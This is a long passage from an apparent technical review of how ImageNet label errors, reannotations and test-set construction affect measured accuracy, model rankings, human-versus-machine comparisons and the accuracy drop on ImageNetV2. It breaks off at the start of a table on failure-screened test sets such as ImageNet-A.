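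The subtraction gives a negative number for GPT-5.4. The model often names a valid object other than the one in the original label, so its valid answers outnumber its matches. It may still match some wrong labels, but these totals don't show that it does.

ReImageNet's annotators found no ImageNet class in 1,886 images. Comparing a model's accuracy with and without these images gives the exact number on which it matches the original label. EVA-02 does so on about 1,420 of them, or 75%. Adding the minimum of 1,370 gives about 2,790 matches with wrong labels, which contribute 5.6 points to its top-1 accuracy of 90.7%.

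Learning ImageNet's labeling patterns can't explain all of this. GPT-5.4 matches the original label on 40% of the images without a valid class. Many of these images probably show something that resembles the labeled class, and the software that turns GPT-5.4's descriptions into class names always picks the nearest class.

Kisel and colleagues' partial reannotation, published in 2026, supports the same caution. They report how many of each model's answers are correct under both the old and the new labels, which makes it possible to count exactly how often each model matched a wrong label on an image with a valid class. EVA-02 matched about 1,800 of 2,972 such labels, or 61%. SigLIP 2, which did not train on ImageNet's labels, matched 48%, and GPT-4o matched 38%. The gap of about 380 images between EVA-02 and SigLIP 2 is a better guide to what training on ImageNet's labels adds than the full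 1,800. SigLIP 2 may also have learned to match some of the wrong labels from its own training data, which pairs images with the kind of text that image search engines also rely on.

### Could copies explain it?

Some validation images also appear in the training set, and a model could match a wrong label by recalling the copy's label. In 2024, Kisel and colleagues examined 797 validation images with exact copies in the training set. Each had a different label in the two sets, so a model that recalled the training label would miss the validation label. Removing these images raised EfficientNetV2's accuracy from 85.6% to 86.5%.

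Near-duplicates, such as cropped copies or two views of the same dam, mostly share a label. But Kisel and colleagues found only 269 validation images with a near-duplicate in the training set, too few to explain EVA-02's matches. Removing those images changed EfficientNetV2's accuracy by 0.03 points. Their search could have missed looser resemblances. In the class "planetarium", 34 of the 50 validation images show the same building in Buenos Aires, which also appears many times in the training set.

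### Were the labels really wrong?

The remaining possibility is that EVA-02 is right and the reannotators are wrong. For wildlife especially, an original label from an expert website could easily be better than a non-expert's correction. Corrections in other classes can also be wrong. When Kisel and colleagues had annotators review disputed corrections, they rejected the first correction entirely in about half of the single-label cases. If many of the 4,150 "wrong" labels are right, EVA-02's matching predictions are right too.

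An expert's labels can be used to test this. For Kisel and colleagues' 2024 study, an expert relabeled four classes of the weasel family and gave usable labels for 159 validation images. The expert agreed with the original label on 112 of these images and rejected it on the other 47. Kisel and colleagues later tested models on the 159 images, after renaming the class "black-footed ferret" to "domestic ferret" because nearly all its images show domestic animals.

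On the 112 confirmed labels, EVA-02, EfficientNet-L2, SigLIP 2 and GPT-4o are about equally accurate, at 88% to 93%. But the accuracy figures imply that EVA-02 matches 16 of the 47 rejected, wrong labels and EfficientNet-L2 18, while SigLIP 2 matches 4 and GPT-4o 3. SigLIP 2 gives the expert's answer on 42 of these 47 images and EVA-02 on 27. Neither non-expert mistakes nor greater skill at recognizing the animals can explain this difference.

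The class "polecat" accounts for part of it. The expert confirmed only 32% of its 50 validation labels, mostly because many of the animals are domestic ferrets. EVA-02 nevertheless matches 60% of the original labels, compared with 34% for SigLIP 2 and 10% for GPT-4o. The same animals are mixed up in the training labels, so a model trained on them has learned to call some ferrets polecats. Kisel and colleagues suggest that the supervised models have overfitted to the original labels. Their evidence comes from one expert and four classes with unusually bad labels, so the rate of 16 in 47 can't be applied to ImageNet as a whole.

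## Do faulty labels change which model looks best?

EVA-02 matches wrong labels more often than SigLIP 2 and GPT-4o do. These matches count as correct, which raises its score relative to theirs. Whether this changes a ranking depends on how far apart the models' scores are and on which images have wrong labels.

### Errors unrelated to the models

In the simple formula for measured accuracy, labeling errors are independent of the models' mistakes. Subtracting one model's measured accuracy from another's gives

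measured gap = true gap × (1 − eK/(K − 1))

where e is the share of wrong labels and K is the number of classes. The gap shrinks, but on average the better model stays ahead as long as e is below (K − 1)/K, which is 90% for MNIST and 99.9% for ImageNet. *Robust Loss Functions under Label Noise for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) proves that the best classifier remains the best up to the same threshold, for a family of measures that includes the error rate. A smaller gap is easier for chance to hide, so a finite test set can still get the order wrong.

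The ranking of models is less reliable when some classes have more wrong labels than others. Suppose a test set is half cats and half dogs. All the dogs have the right label, but 40% of the cats are labeled "dog". Model A recognizes every cat and 92% of the dogs, so its true accuracy is 96%. Model B recognizes every dog and 90% of the cats, so its true accuracy is 95%. Measured against the faulty labels, model A scores 76% and model B scores 79%. A perfect model would score 80%, ahead of both. Chen and colleagues proved that a perfect model ranks first under errors of this kind, but their theorem doesn't cover the order of imperfect models.

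The chance of a wrong label can also vary from image to image. In that case, *Making Risk Minimization Tolerant to Label Noise* (2014) proves that the most accurate classifier still ranks first if that classifier makes no errors, but gives no guarantee otherwise.

### When the worse model wins

Dorner and Hardt (2024), in *Don’t Label Twice*, work out the expected gap between two models on a two-class problem. Only images on which the models disagree affect the gap, and on each of those exactly one model is right. Let b be the share of images on which only the better model is right, and w the share on which only the worse one is. Let q_b and q_w be the shares of correct labels in these two groups. Then

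expected measured gap = (2q_b − 1)b − (2q_w − 1)w

Suppose only the better model is right on 6% of the images (b) and only the worse model is right on 4% (w), a true lead of 2 points. Suppose also that every faulty label in these two groups matches the mistaken model's answer. If 90% of the labels are correct in both groups, the measured lead is 1.6 points. If 75% are correct in the first group and 95% in the second, the worse model comes out 0.6 points ahead.

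The better model keeps its lead, on average, whenever q_b is at least as large as q_w. This condition is plausible in many cases, because images that the better model gets wrong tend to be difficult for annotators too. The condition can fail if the worse model has learned to repeat the labels' mistakes. The worse model then gets credit for matching wrong labels on images that the better model classifies correctly, as EVA-02 does when it calls some ferrets polecats.

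### More labels or more images?

Benchmark creators can reduce random errors by collecting several labels per image and taking the majority. Dorner and Hardt show that this is usually a poor use of a fixed budget if the aim is to find the better of two classifiers.

Suppose each label has a 75% chance of being right and there is money for 1,500 labels. With three labels per image, 84% of the majority labels are right, but the test set has only 500 images. The better model's expected measured lead is 69% of its true lead with majority labels and 50% with single labels, so majority labels make it 1.375 times as large. Using single labels on 1,500 images instead reduces the chance variation in the measured lead by a factor of √3, or 1.73, which more than makes up for the smaller expected lead. If the models' true accuracies are 85% and 80% and their errors are independent, the better model scores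 higher about 96% of the time with 1,500 single labels and about 92% of the time with 500 majority labels.

Dorner and Hardt prove that one label per image is best for comparing models when the labeling budget is large enough. They also checked more than four billion combinations of settings numerically and found no exception among small budgets. The proof covers only tasks with two classes, and the advice assumes that unlabeled images cost almost nothing. The advice doesn't apply to someone who needs a model's exact accuracy, since single labels leave more errors in the score.

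It also doesn't help when annotators make the same mistake, such as calling a sidewinder a horned viper. Dorner and Hardt therefore recommend first collecting several labels on a small sample, so that the creators can improve the instructions or find annotators with the right expertise.

### ResNet-18 and ResNet-50

In 2021, Northcutt and colleagues tested whether real label errors changed the ranking of 34 ImageNet models. They corrected the labels of the 1,428 images for which most workers had preferred the class predicted by the model that had flagged the image, and dropped another 1,488 for which the workers had not agreed on a single replacement. Corrected images made up 2.9% of the remaining test set, and the ranking hardly changed.

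On the 1,428 corrected images alone, many models moved a long way. PyTorch and Keras are software libraries that supply ready-trained models.

| Model | Accuracy on original labels | Rank | Accuracy on corrected labels | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NASNet-large (Keras) | 19.6% | 1 | 66.3% | 29 |
| ResNet-50 (Keras) | 14.9% | 9 | 66.8% | 28 |
| ResNet-50 (PyTorch) | 13.5% | 20 | 73.7% | 2 |
| AlexNet (PyTorch) | 11.1% | 31 | 59.0% | 34 |
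| ResNet-18 (PyTorch) | 6.5% | 34 | 82.4% | 1 |

Northcutt and colleagues then calculated how the models would compare if mislabeled images were more common. They simulated this by removing correctly labeled images at random, and scored the models on the corrected labels. They report that ResNet-18, a network with 18 layers, overtakes the 50-layer ResNet-50 when mislabeled images make up 9% of the set.

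This figure is hard to reconcile with the accuracies in the table. ResNet-18 leads the PyTorch ResNet-50 by 8.7 points on the mislabeled images. If the two were equally accurate when mislabeled images made up 9% of the test set, ResNet-50 could lead by only 0.9 points on the rest. The standard versions of these networks are about six points apart on ImageNet, so the mislabeled share would have to reach around 40% before they were equal. For CIFAR-10, the paper reports that VGG-11 overtakes the larger VGG-19 when the mislabeled share rises by 5 points, but this depends on 18 corrected images, of which VGG-11 got 12 right and VGG-19 got 7.

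Northcutt and colleagues suggest that larger models learn more of the systematic labeling errors, and that smaller models may be the better choice where labels are poor. Model size can't fully explain the rankings, because the two versions of ResNet-50 have the same design but rank 2nd and 28th on the corrected labels. PyTorch models take the first 12 places, and AlexNet, an early and much less accurate network, comes last. The selection of images may also matter, because a ResNet-50 flagged them and the class it predicted became the corrected label, which favors models that make similar predictions.

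### Thirteen models and 625 classes

The partial reannotation by Kisel and colleagues is a better test, because the annotators could choose any ImageNet class instead of judging one model's alternative label. It covers 31,250 images from 625 classes. The table shows multi-label accuracy on the new labels, where any prediction counts as correct if the image has no valid class.

| Model | Type | Original labels | New labels | Place |
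|---|---|---|---|---|
| EVA-02 | Supervised | 90.13% | 90.04% | 1 → 1 |
| EffNet-L2 | Supervised | 88.17% | 88.91% | 2 → 2 |
| EffNetV2 | Supervised | 85.28% | 86.53% | 3 → 5 |
| DINOv3, nearest neighbors | Uses training labels | 84.18% | 85.61% | 4 → 7 |
| SigLIP2-g | Image–text | 84.14% | 87.12% | 5 → 3 |
| SigLIP2 | Image–text | 83.30% | 86.83% | 6 → 4 |
| SigLIP | Image–text | 82.40% | 86.45% | 7 → 6 |
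| DINOv3, text | Image–text | 80.96% | 85.02% | 8 → 8 |
| GPT-4o | Multimodal language model | 76.40% | 82.36% | 9 → 9 |
| Qwen3-VL | Multimodal language model | 68.74% | 76.68% | 10 → 10 |
| InternVL3.5 | Multimodal language model | 64.31% | 72.57% | 11 → 11 |
| LLaVA-OneVision | Multimodal language model | 62.00% | 70.58% | 12 → 12 |
| PaliGemma 2 | Multimodal language model | 37.11% | 47.94% | 13 → 13 |

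EVA-02's lead over GPT-4o falls from 13.7 to 7.7 points, or to 8.0 if the new score leaves out the images without a valid class. Most models keep their rank, and only 5 of the 78 pairs change order, all among five models that were within 2.9 points of each other. Kisel and colleagues rank SigLIP2-g fourth and DINOv3 fifth on the original labels, and by that ranking no model moves more than two places. However, the two models' accuracies put DINOv3 ahead by about a dozen images.

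The change in third place comes from the mislabeled images. EffNetV2 and SigLIP2-g both score 92.3% on images whose original label is valid. On the 2,972 images with a wrong label and at least one valid class, SigLIP2-g scores 34% and EffNetV2 28%.

GPT-4o also scores higher than EVA-02 on the mislabeled images (38% vs. 28%), but it scores lower on the correctly labeled ones (86% vs. 96%). Both gaps are about 10 percentage points, so GPT-4o would overtake EVA-02 only if about half the images were mislabeled, and in this set about 10% are.

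The table includes two versions of DINOv3, which learned to represent images without using labels. One version classifies a new image by finding the most similar images in ImageNet's training set and using their labels. The other matches images to class names. The version that uses ImageNet's labels leads by 3.2 points on the original labels and 0.6 on the new ones. It is also the larger model, but size alone wouldn't explain why the lead shrinks.

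The full ReImageNet gives a similar result for ten models, including newer multimodal ones. Volkov and colleagues find no change in the first two places or the last three, while the five models in between move by up to two places. These five are the same as in the partial reannotation and end in the same order. On images with a valid class, EVA-02's lead over GPT-5.4 falls from 18.8 to 13.7 points. With labels from the other reannotations, the lead ranges from 10.9 to 18.1 points.

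### A ranking that does turn over

The four weasel classes that an expert relabeled show what happens when wrong labels are common and systematic. About 30% of the 159 original labels are wrong. Kisel and colleagues tested 12 of their models on these images:

| Model | Original labels | Expert's labels |
|---|---|---|
| EffNet-L2 | 75.5% | 80.5% |
| EVA-02 | 73.6% | 80.5% |
| SigLIP2-g | 67.9% | 91.8% |
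| GPT-4o | 64.2% | 84.3% |

The four models that use ImageNet's training labels rank highest on the original labels, but they rank below all the image–text models and GPT-4o on the expert's labels. The sample is small, at 159 images, but SigLIP2-g matches the expert's labels on 18 more images than EVA-02 does.

### How close are the models?

A ranking can stay the same when the labels change because the models' scores are far apart. *Whose Gold?* (2026) makes this point about leaderboards where people vote for the better of two language models' answers. When crowd workers replaced experts as voters, the win rates of six models changed by −2.1 to +2.8 points. The ranking stayed the same, but the paper calculates that any two models less than about 4.3 points apart would have had at least a 5% chance of trading places. *SALUS* (2026) estimates that 37% of the labels are wrong on a benchmark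 for turning questions into database queries, and that the leading system can't be reliably distinguished from the next 20.

ImageNet's labels are better than that. Even on ImageNet-Hard, a collection of images that models often get wrong, Guo found that correcting the labels moved the top ten models by at most two places. But on the original labels, a more accurate model could barely outscore EVA-02. By ReImageNet's count, a perfect model that also guessed the original label whenever it was valid would match only about 20 more labels than EVA-02 does.

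A model that made no mistakes but chose at random among each image's valid labels would match only about 72% of the original labels. That is roughly GPT-5.4's score, and it would place the model near eighth among the ten that Volkov and colleagues tested. The stability of the rankings so far is therefore weak evidence about how a new model would rank if it chose among valid labels differently.

### The effect of the test format

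A multimodal language model's score also depends on whether it receives the list of classes. Kisel and colleagues compared open answers, given without the list, with answers given when the model had the full list. They scored the second kind in two ways, either counting a name that wasn't on the list as wrong or replacing it with the closest class. The table gives accuracy on the new labels.

| Model | Open answer | List, other names wrong | List, closest name |
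|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 77.6% | 81.3% | 82.4% |
| Qwen3-VL | 76.7% | 71.4% | 74.4% |
| LLaVA-OneVision | 70.6% | 52.8% | 62.8% |
| InternVL3.5 | 68.2% | 72.4% | 72.6% |

The order of the four models is different in every column. All the scores are 6 to 10 points lower on the original labels, but the order within each column is the same. So the format affects how these models rank, but correcting the labels doesn't. LLaVA-OneVision's score drops most with the strict list because 27% of its answers are not on it. The table of 13 models uses each multimodal model's best format, so it shows the smallest possible gap to the supervised classifiers.

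Using multiple-choice questions can change whether a model scores above or below a supervised classifier. On a sample of 625 images, GPT-4o chose the original label 99.6% of the time when the other three options were random classes. EVA-02 scored 90%, but it has to choose among 1,000 classes. GPT-4o's score fell to 90.7% when the wrong options were classes that EVA-02 tends to confuse with the right one, and to 74.7% when GPT-4o chose from the full list of classes.

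The grouping of images also affects measured accuracy. Kisel and colleagues sent GPT-4o ten images at a time. It tended to give the whole group one label, so its accuracy on the original labels was higher when all ten came from the same class (86.0%) than when they were grouped at random (75.8%). This 10.2-point difference is larger than the 6 points it gained from corrected labels.

### People against machines

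Claims that machines outperform people on ImageNet are also rankings based on single labels. The usual figure for human performance, a top-5 error of 5.1%, comes from Russakovsky and colleagues and is the error of one trained annotator who labeled 1,500 test images. In 2015, researchers described networks with errors just below 5% as better than people.

A difference of a few tenths of a point is only a few images in 1,500, and chance could move the annotator's error rate by about 1.1 points either way. One person's score is also weak evidence of what other people could do with more practice. Hardt (2025), in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, lists human-machine comparisons among the cases where critics find test scores most misleading.

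The labels may also have favored the networks, which could learn from the training set how images tended to be labeled, while the annotator had seen far fewer examples. Such an advantage can put the worse of two classifiers ahead. Russakovsky and colleagues found only five wrong labels in the 1,500 images, which would be too few to matter much. But if the true share of wrong labels were close to the 12% that ReImageNet found in the validation set, the annotator's five guesses per image must have included more than half of those wrong labels, since the error was only 5.1%. A fair comparison needs several valid labels per image, and Shankar and colleagues later tested people and models this way.

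## How much of the accuracy drop on a new test set comes from labels?

Shankar and colleagues compared people and models on ImageNet's validation set and ImageNetV2. Recht and colleagues had built ImageNetV2 in 2019 to test whether accuracy on ImageNet carries over to new images from the same source. It was meant to be no harder than the original, unlike ImageNet-A and similar sets, which collect images that models get wrong. But models lost 11 to 14 points of top-1 accuracy on ImageNetV2.

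### Repeating ImageNet's procedure

Recht and colleagues collected candidate photographs from Flickr, which ImageNet's creators had also used, with upload dates similar to those of ImageNet's images. They gave Mechanical Turk workers a close copy of ImageNet's original task, showing each grid of 48 pictures to at least ten workers. Some of the pictures were from ImageNet's validation set, so the selection frequencies for old and new images came from the same workers.

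To make the new set comparable to ImageNet, Recht and colleagues matched the distribution of selection frequencies in each class. If 40% of ImageNet's goldfish pictures had a selection frequency between 0.6 and 0.8, four of the ten new goldfish pictures would come from that range. Finally, they looked through the selected images and removed any wrong labels they noticed. The finished set has 10,000 images, ten per class.

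| Model | ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| PNASNet | 82.9% | 72.2% | 10.7 |
| ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 11.3 |
| VGG-19 | 74.2% | 61.9% | 12.3 |
| AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 12.5 |

To sort out the possible causes, let A(S) and A(S′) be a model's accuracy on the old and new test sets, and let A(D) and A(D′) be its accuracy on the distributions from which the two sets came. Then

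A(S) − A(S′) = [A(S) − A(D)] + [A(D) − A(D′)] + [A(D′) − A(S′)]

The last bracket is chance. With 10,000 images, it should be under two points even at 99.99% confidence, so it can't explain the drop.

The opening bracket measures overfitting to the test set. Developers had compared models on the same 50,000 images for years, and a model that wins such comparisons may suit those particular images. Newer models have more of these comparisons behind them, so they should lose more on new images. In fact they lose slightly less. In percentage points, the models follow the line

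new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2

and their order hardly changes. Recht and colleagues concede that this doesn't rule out a form of overfitting that costs every model the same amount. They consider the middle bracket, a difference between the two kinds of images, the likelier cause.

The slope of 1.11 could come from harder images alone. Recht and colleagues sketch a model in which each image has a difficulty τ, each classifier has a skill s, and the classifier is right with probability Φ(s − τ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the difficulties follow a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², the classifier's accuracy is

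Φ((s − μ)/√(σ² + 1))

Raising the average difficulty μ lowers the value inside Φ by the same amount for every classifier. A shift of 0.34 would take AlexNet from 56.5% to 43% and PNASNet from 82.9% to 73%, close to the observed accuracies. PNASNet loses fewer points because Φ is flatter at high accuracies, so its smaller drop doesn't necessarily mean that it handles new images better.

Recht and colleagues built two other versions of the new set from the same pool of candidates. "ImageNetV2" usually refers to the MatchedFrequency version.

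| Version | Images chosen | Average selection frequency | Average change in top-1 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| MatchedFrequency | Same mix of selection frequencies as ImageNet | 0.73 | −11.8 |
| Threshold0.7 | Selection frequency of at least 0.7 | 0.85 | −3.2 |
| TopImages | The ten most often selected in each class | 0.93 | +2.1 |

Accuracy varies by 14 points across the three versions, about as much as it varies among all the tested convolutional networks that improved on AlexNet. So accuracy depends heavily on how readily people accept an image's label. But ImageNet's original images had an average selection frequency of 0.71 in this experiment, slightly below MatchedFrequency's 0.73, so by that measure MatchedFrequency should have been no harder than the original set.

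### Does ImageNetV2 have more wrong labels?

Wrong labels alone account for little of the drop. Guo puts the share of wrong labels at 11.9% in ImageNetV2, based on a human reannotation, compared with 11.1% in ImageNet. By the simple formula for measured accuracy, the difference of 0.8 percentage points would lower ResNet-152's accuracy by about 0.7 points. About 24% of ImageNetV2's labels would have to be wrong to account for the model's whole drop of 11.3 points.

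The two percentages come from different reannotations, so the true difference could be larger or smaller. Volkov and colleagues also made an estimate using only images on which GPT-5.4 and SigLIP2-g give the same answer. On ImageNet, that answer is wrong for 4.7% of these images, according to ReImageNet's labels. On ImageNetV2, it conflicts with ImageNetV2's own labels for 11.2%. They take the excess over 4.7%, which is 436 images, as a lower bound on the number of mislabeled images in ImageNetV2.

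This isn't a safe lower bound. Each ImageNetV2 image has only one label, so in some of the conflicts both models may have named another object in the picture. The two models may also share more mistakes on harder images.

The same number of wrong labels can also lower a model's measured accuracy more on one test set than on the other. On ImageNet, EVA-02 gains 5.6 points of top-1 accuracy by matching wrong labels. If it matched wrong labels only half as often on ImageNetV2, its accuracy there would be nearly 3 points lower for that reason alone.

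### How noisy votes let in harder images

Engstrom and colleagues found a flaw in how Recht and colleagues matched the two sets. Ten votes give only a rough estimate of an image's true selection frequency, the share of a very large crowd that would select it.

They compare the problem to matching two piles of coins. The coins in one pile always land heads, and the coins in the other are fair. Someone flips every coin ten times and keeps the fair coins that landed heads every time, about one in a thousand. The recorded flips of these coins match those of the rigged ones, but the coins are still fair, so about half of their next flips will be tails.

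The Flickr candidates resemble the fair coins because they were raw search results, and workers would reject many of them. ImageNet's images had already passed a check. If a candidate and an ImageNet photograph both got eight votes out of ten, the candidate's score was more likely to overstate how often workers would select it.

A toy model shows how large this effect can be. Suppose the candidates' true selection frequencies, s, follow a Beta(2, 2) distribution, a symmetrical hump between 0 and 1 with a mean of 0.5, and ImageNet's follow a Beta(3, 2) distribution, with a mean of 0.6. An image with true frequency s is then 2s times as common in ImageNet as among the candidates, so perfect matching would accept candidates in proportion to s.

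Nobody knows s, however, only the number of votes. In this model, images with k votes out of ten are (k + 2)/7 times as common in ImageNet as among the candidates, so matching on votes accepts candidates in that proportion. A candidate with true frequency s gets 10s votes on average, which makes its average weight

(10s + 2)/7 = (10/14) × 2s + 4/14

The term containing 2s represents perfect matching. The constant term, 4/14, is the same for every candidate image, however few people would select it. The matched set is therefore a mixture in which 71% of the images follow ImageNet's distribution and 29% follow the unfiltered pool's. Its average true selection frequency is 0.57, although the votes used for matching average 0.60.

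More generally, if the candidates follow Beta(α, β) and ImageNet follows Beta(α + 1, β), the share that follows the unfiltered pool is (α + β)/(n + α + β), where n is the number of votes per image. With 40 votes per image instead of ten, this share would fall from 29% to 9%.

New votes should reveal the difference. Engstrom and colleagues collected 40 votes per image and found an average selection frequency of 85.2% for ImageNet and 80.7% for ImageNetV2. This put ImageNetV2 4.5 points behind, although it had been 2 points ahead on the original votes.

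Because they had also changed the experimental setup, they checked the explanation against the original votes. When they repeated the matching with only five votes per image, the accuracy drop grew from 12 to 14 points, as expected if noise was the cause. They also matched on five votes and checked the result with the remaining votes. The votes used for matching overstated the selection frequency by 2 to 3 points.

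To estimate the effect on accuracy, Engstrom and colleagues reweighted ImageNetV2's images so that their selection frequencies would follow ImageNet's distribution. Reweighting with the 40 new votes reduced the average drop from 11.7 points to 5.7, but 40 votes are still noisy, so some bias remained. They estimated it in two ways. The jackknife, which recalculates the result with one vote left out at a time, gave a drop of 4.6 points. Fitting a statistical model of the true selection frequencies gave a drop of 3.6 points, plus or minus 1.5.

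By the last estimate, the difference in selection frequency accounts for 8.1 points of the 11.7-point drop. Correcting for this difference also lowers the slope of the line relating old and new accuracy from 1.13 to 1.01, so better models no longer appear to lose less accuracy.

Engstrom and colleagues suggest that even the 3.6 points may be partly due to the procedure. Some workers accept more images than others regardless of what the images show, which adds noise that the correction doesn't account for. ImageNet's images were also accepted by two groups of workers, years apart, whose standards may have differed slightly, while the new images had to be accepted only by the later group.

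This explains why ImageNetV2 is harder than Recht and colleagues intended, but it doesn't show whether its labels are the cause. Workers may reject an image because its label is wrong or because the object is small, half hidden or unfamiliar. A model that misses a half-hidden dog has still made a mistake. The 8.1 points therefore include both unfair scoring and real failures on harder photographs.

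### People do equally well on both sets

If faulty labels caused the drop, people scored against the same labels should lose accuracy too. Shankar and colleagues tested this on five members of their team. The five practiced on other validation images, with extra training on groups such as terriers and monkeys, and had a written guide to telling similar classes apart. Each then labeled the same 2,000 photographs, choosing from all 1,000 classes. Half the photographs came from each set, and the order was shuffled. The labeling took a median of 36 hours per person.

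The table gives multi-label accuracy for the five people and three models. AdvProp and FixRes were among the best models at the time, and FixRes had also trained on a billion Instagram images.

| | ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 84.2% | 75.7% | 8.4 |
| AdvProp | 93.6% | 88.3% | 5.3 |
| FixRes | 95.5% | 89.6% | 5.9 |
| Person A | 91.9% | 91.1% | 0.8 |
| Person B | 94.7% | 93.9% | 0.8 |
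| Person C | 96.2% | 96.7% | −0.5 |
| Person D | 95.7% | 94.8% | 0.9 |
| Person E | 97.3% | 96.5% | 0.7 |

With 1,000 images from each set, chance can shift a person's measured accuracy drop by nearly 2 points in either direction. People may therefore find ImageNetV2 slightly harder, but their accuracy clearly doesn't fall by 5 points.

The models' drops are smaller than the usual 11 to 14 points, partly because of the multi-label scoring. Some of the photographs may also have come from the easier versions of ImageNetV2, since Shankar and colleagues had annotated images from all three versions. But an even mix of the three would lower top-1 accuracy by only about 4 points, and the drops in the table are larger, so most of the photographs probably came from MatchedFrequency.

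The models lose accuracy on ImageNetV2 even on photographs that people label quickly. On images that people took a median of at most a minute to label, FixRes fell from 96.2% on ImageNet to 92.3% on ImageNetV2, and ResNet-50 fell from 86.8% to 79.6%. These images made up about three-quarters of each sample, so a few confusing photographs can't account for the whole drop.

The comparison may favor people. Three of the five had helped annotate the images, although they then spent six months away from them. The other two, persons D and E, had never seen the images, and their results show the same pattern. All five also helped decide afterwards which answers were valid, without seeing which ones they had given. If they shared a mistaken belief about a kind of monkey, wrong answers based on it could count as correct.

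This is less likely to matter for inanimate objects, which are easier for people to identify. On those classes, Person C scored 99.1% on ImageNet and 99.8% on ImageNetV2, while FixRes scored 95.0% and 89.1%.

A more serious concern is that the reviewers checked every human answer but not every answer from the newer models. Most of the valid labels came from the predictions of 72 models published by 2018, before AdvProp and FixRes. A valid answer that no reviewer had seen would count as wrong. Vasudevan and colleagues found that 44% of ViT-3B's apparent mistakes shouldn't count as mistakes. If the same were true of FixRes on both test sets, its error rate would fall from 4.5% to 2.5% on the original set and from 10.4% to 5.8% on the new one. Its accuracy drop would then shrink from 5.9 to 3.3 points, which is still several times larger than the average human drop of 0.5 points.

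### Does the drop disappear when every valid label counts?

Anzaku, Mousavi and colleagues (2024) argue in *The Impact of the Single-Label Assumption in Image Recognition Benchmarking* that the drop comes largely from single-label scoring. They tested 315 models on ImageNet, using ReaL's labels, and on ImageNetV2, using their own team's labels.

| Measure | Drop across models | Models with a drop below 1 point |
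|---|---|---|
| Top-1 accuracy | 6 to 14 points | 0 |
| Multi-label accuracy | 0 to 11 points | 78 |
| Average subgroup accuracy | 0 to 6 points | 4 |

The last measure uses what Anzaku and colleagues call variable top-k scoring to test whether a model can find all the valid labels. If an image has k valid labels, the model's k most probable classes count as its answers. For the photograph of the computer mouse, which has eight valid labels, the model would give eight answers. The researchers then group images by their number of valid labels, score each group, and average the scores. Each group counts equally, so having more crowded photographs in a test set doesn't by itself lower the average.

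The published formula for this measure can't be the one used to calculate the results. It gives credit for every class that the model correctly leaves out, so a model that missed both labels of a two-label image would still score 99.6%. Yet the best model in the study scored only 74.5% on a test set made by pasting cut-out objects onto black backgrounds. Without the actual formula, the range of 0 to 6 points is hard to interpret.

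The multi-label result has a different weakness, which is that the two sets of labels come from different procedures. Anzaku, Hong and colleagues (2024) describe how they made the ImageNetV2 labels in *Leveraging Human-Machine Interactions for Computer Vision Dataset Quality Enhancement*. Their procedure was much more likely than ReaL's to find several labels per image:

| | ImageNet (ReaL) | ImageNetV2 |
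|---|---|---|
| Source of proposed classes | Six models | EVA-02 |
| Proposed classes shown per image | Up to 8 | 20 |
| Images that people reviewed | About half | All |
| Images with several labels | 16% | 48% |

Two annotators labeled each ImageNetV2 image. If they disagreed or left out the original label, the image went to a more experienced annotator, who saw the labels chosen so far already ticked. This extra review covered 6,425 of the 10,000 images. Some doubtful labels may have survived because it was easy to leave them ticked.

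Shankar and colleagues applied the same procedure to samples of 1,000 images from each set and found more than one valid label for 30.0% of the ImageNet images and 34.4% of the ImageNetV2 images. The difference is 4.4 points instead of 32, and the ImageNet share is close to ReImageNet's 33.3%.

A 4.4-point difference in the share of multi-object images would have little effect on accuracy. Tsipras and colleagues found that top-1 accuracy is about 10 points lower on these images. If that gap applies here, raising their share by 4.4 points would lower a model's overall accuracy by about 0.4 points, and raising it by 32 points would lower accuracy by 3.2. Even if a model were half as likely to match the label on a multi-object image, the 4.4-point difference would lower accuracy by at most 2.2 points.

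Uneven annotation could easily produce the rest of the apparent improvement. If annotators accept more labels per image in one set, more of the models' answers will count as correct there. On ImageNet alone, switching from one reannotation to another changes EVA-02's multi-label accuracy by almost 12 points, about as much as the original accuracy drop on ImageNetV2.

The 78 models with drops below 1 point therefore don't show that the drop has disappeared. Some newer models probably lose less accuracy than older ones, since even their top-1 drops can be as small as 6 points. But with two labeling procedures, it isn't possible to tell how much of the remaining improvement comes from the models.

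Anzaku and colleagues' results also leave part of the drop unexplained. When they compared images with the same number of labels and required models to find every label, accuracy was still usually lower on ImageNetV2. This conflicts with their conclusion that models do equally well or better on the new set.

### Can the explanations be added?

Engstrom and colleagues explain why the new test set contains harder images, and their correction for selection frequency removes about 8 points from the accuracy drop. Shankar and colleagues used multi-label accuracy, which does not penalize valid answers, and found drops roughly 3 to 6 points smaller than the usual average of 11.7. Adding the two reductions would explain nearly all of the drop, but would count some images twice.

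Shankar and colleagues discuss a photograph labeled "picket fence" in which the fence is behind a bride and groom. Workers looking for picket fences may overlook this one, which lowers the photograph's selection frequency. A model may predict "gown", which is valid but doesn't match the label. If ImageNetV2 has more photographs like this, matching the selection frequencies would remove some of them, and multi-label scoring would stop counting valid answers on the same photographs as errors. The effect of wrong labels can also be attributed to either explanation, because wrong labels lower selection frequency and reannotators replace them.

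Measuring the combined effect would require annotating both sets by the same procedure, then comparing multi-label accuracy on images with equal true selection frequencies. Without that, the best evidence of a real loss is the comparison with people, who classified the same photographs and were scored against the same valid labels. For the strong models of 2020, this loss was probably about 3 to 6 points. The lower figure allows for valid answers that nobody had reviewed.

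Whether the whole drop counts as a failure to generalize depends on what the new images were supposed to test. If they should be exactly as hard as the old ones, the relevant estimate is the 3.6 points left after matching selection frequencies, and some of that may still come from the procedure. If a model should also handle slightly harder photographs that people still recognize, the larger figure is fairer, because people's accuracy barely drops on them.

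## Do test sets of images that models fail measure difficulty or label errors?

ImageNetV2 turned out harder than intended, but other test sets are hard on purpose. Their creators run one or more models on a large pool of labeled images and keep only the images that the models get wrong. Guo calls this a failure screen and the remaining images survivors. An image that several good models fail on may well be hard, but a correct answer also counts as a failure when the label is wrong.

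*Natural Adversarial Examples* (Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues, 2019) screened web photographs to make ImageNet-A. *ImageNet-Hard* (Taesiri, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) screened ImageNet and six related test sets. *ImageNet-D* (Zhang, Pan and colleagues, 2024) screened pictures from an image generator prompted with phrases such as "a backpack in the wheat field".

| Test set | An image survives if | Images kept after human checks |
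|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-A | Two ResNet-50s miss it in all ten crops | 7,500 |
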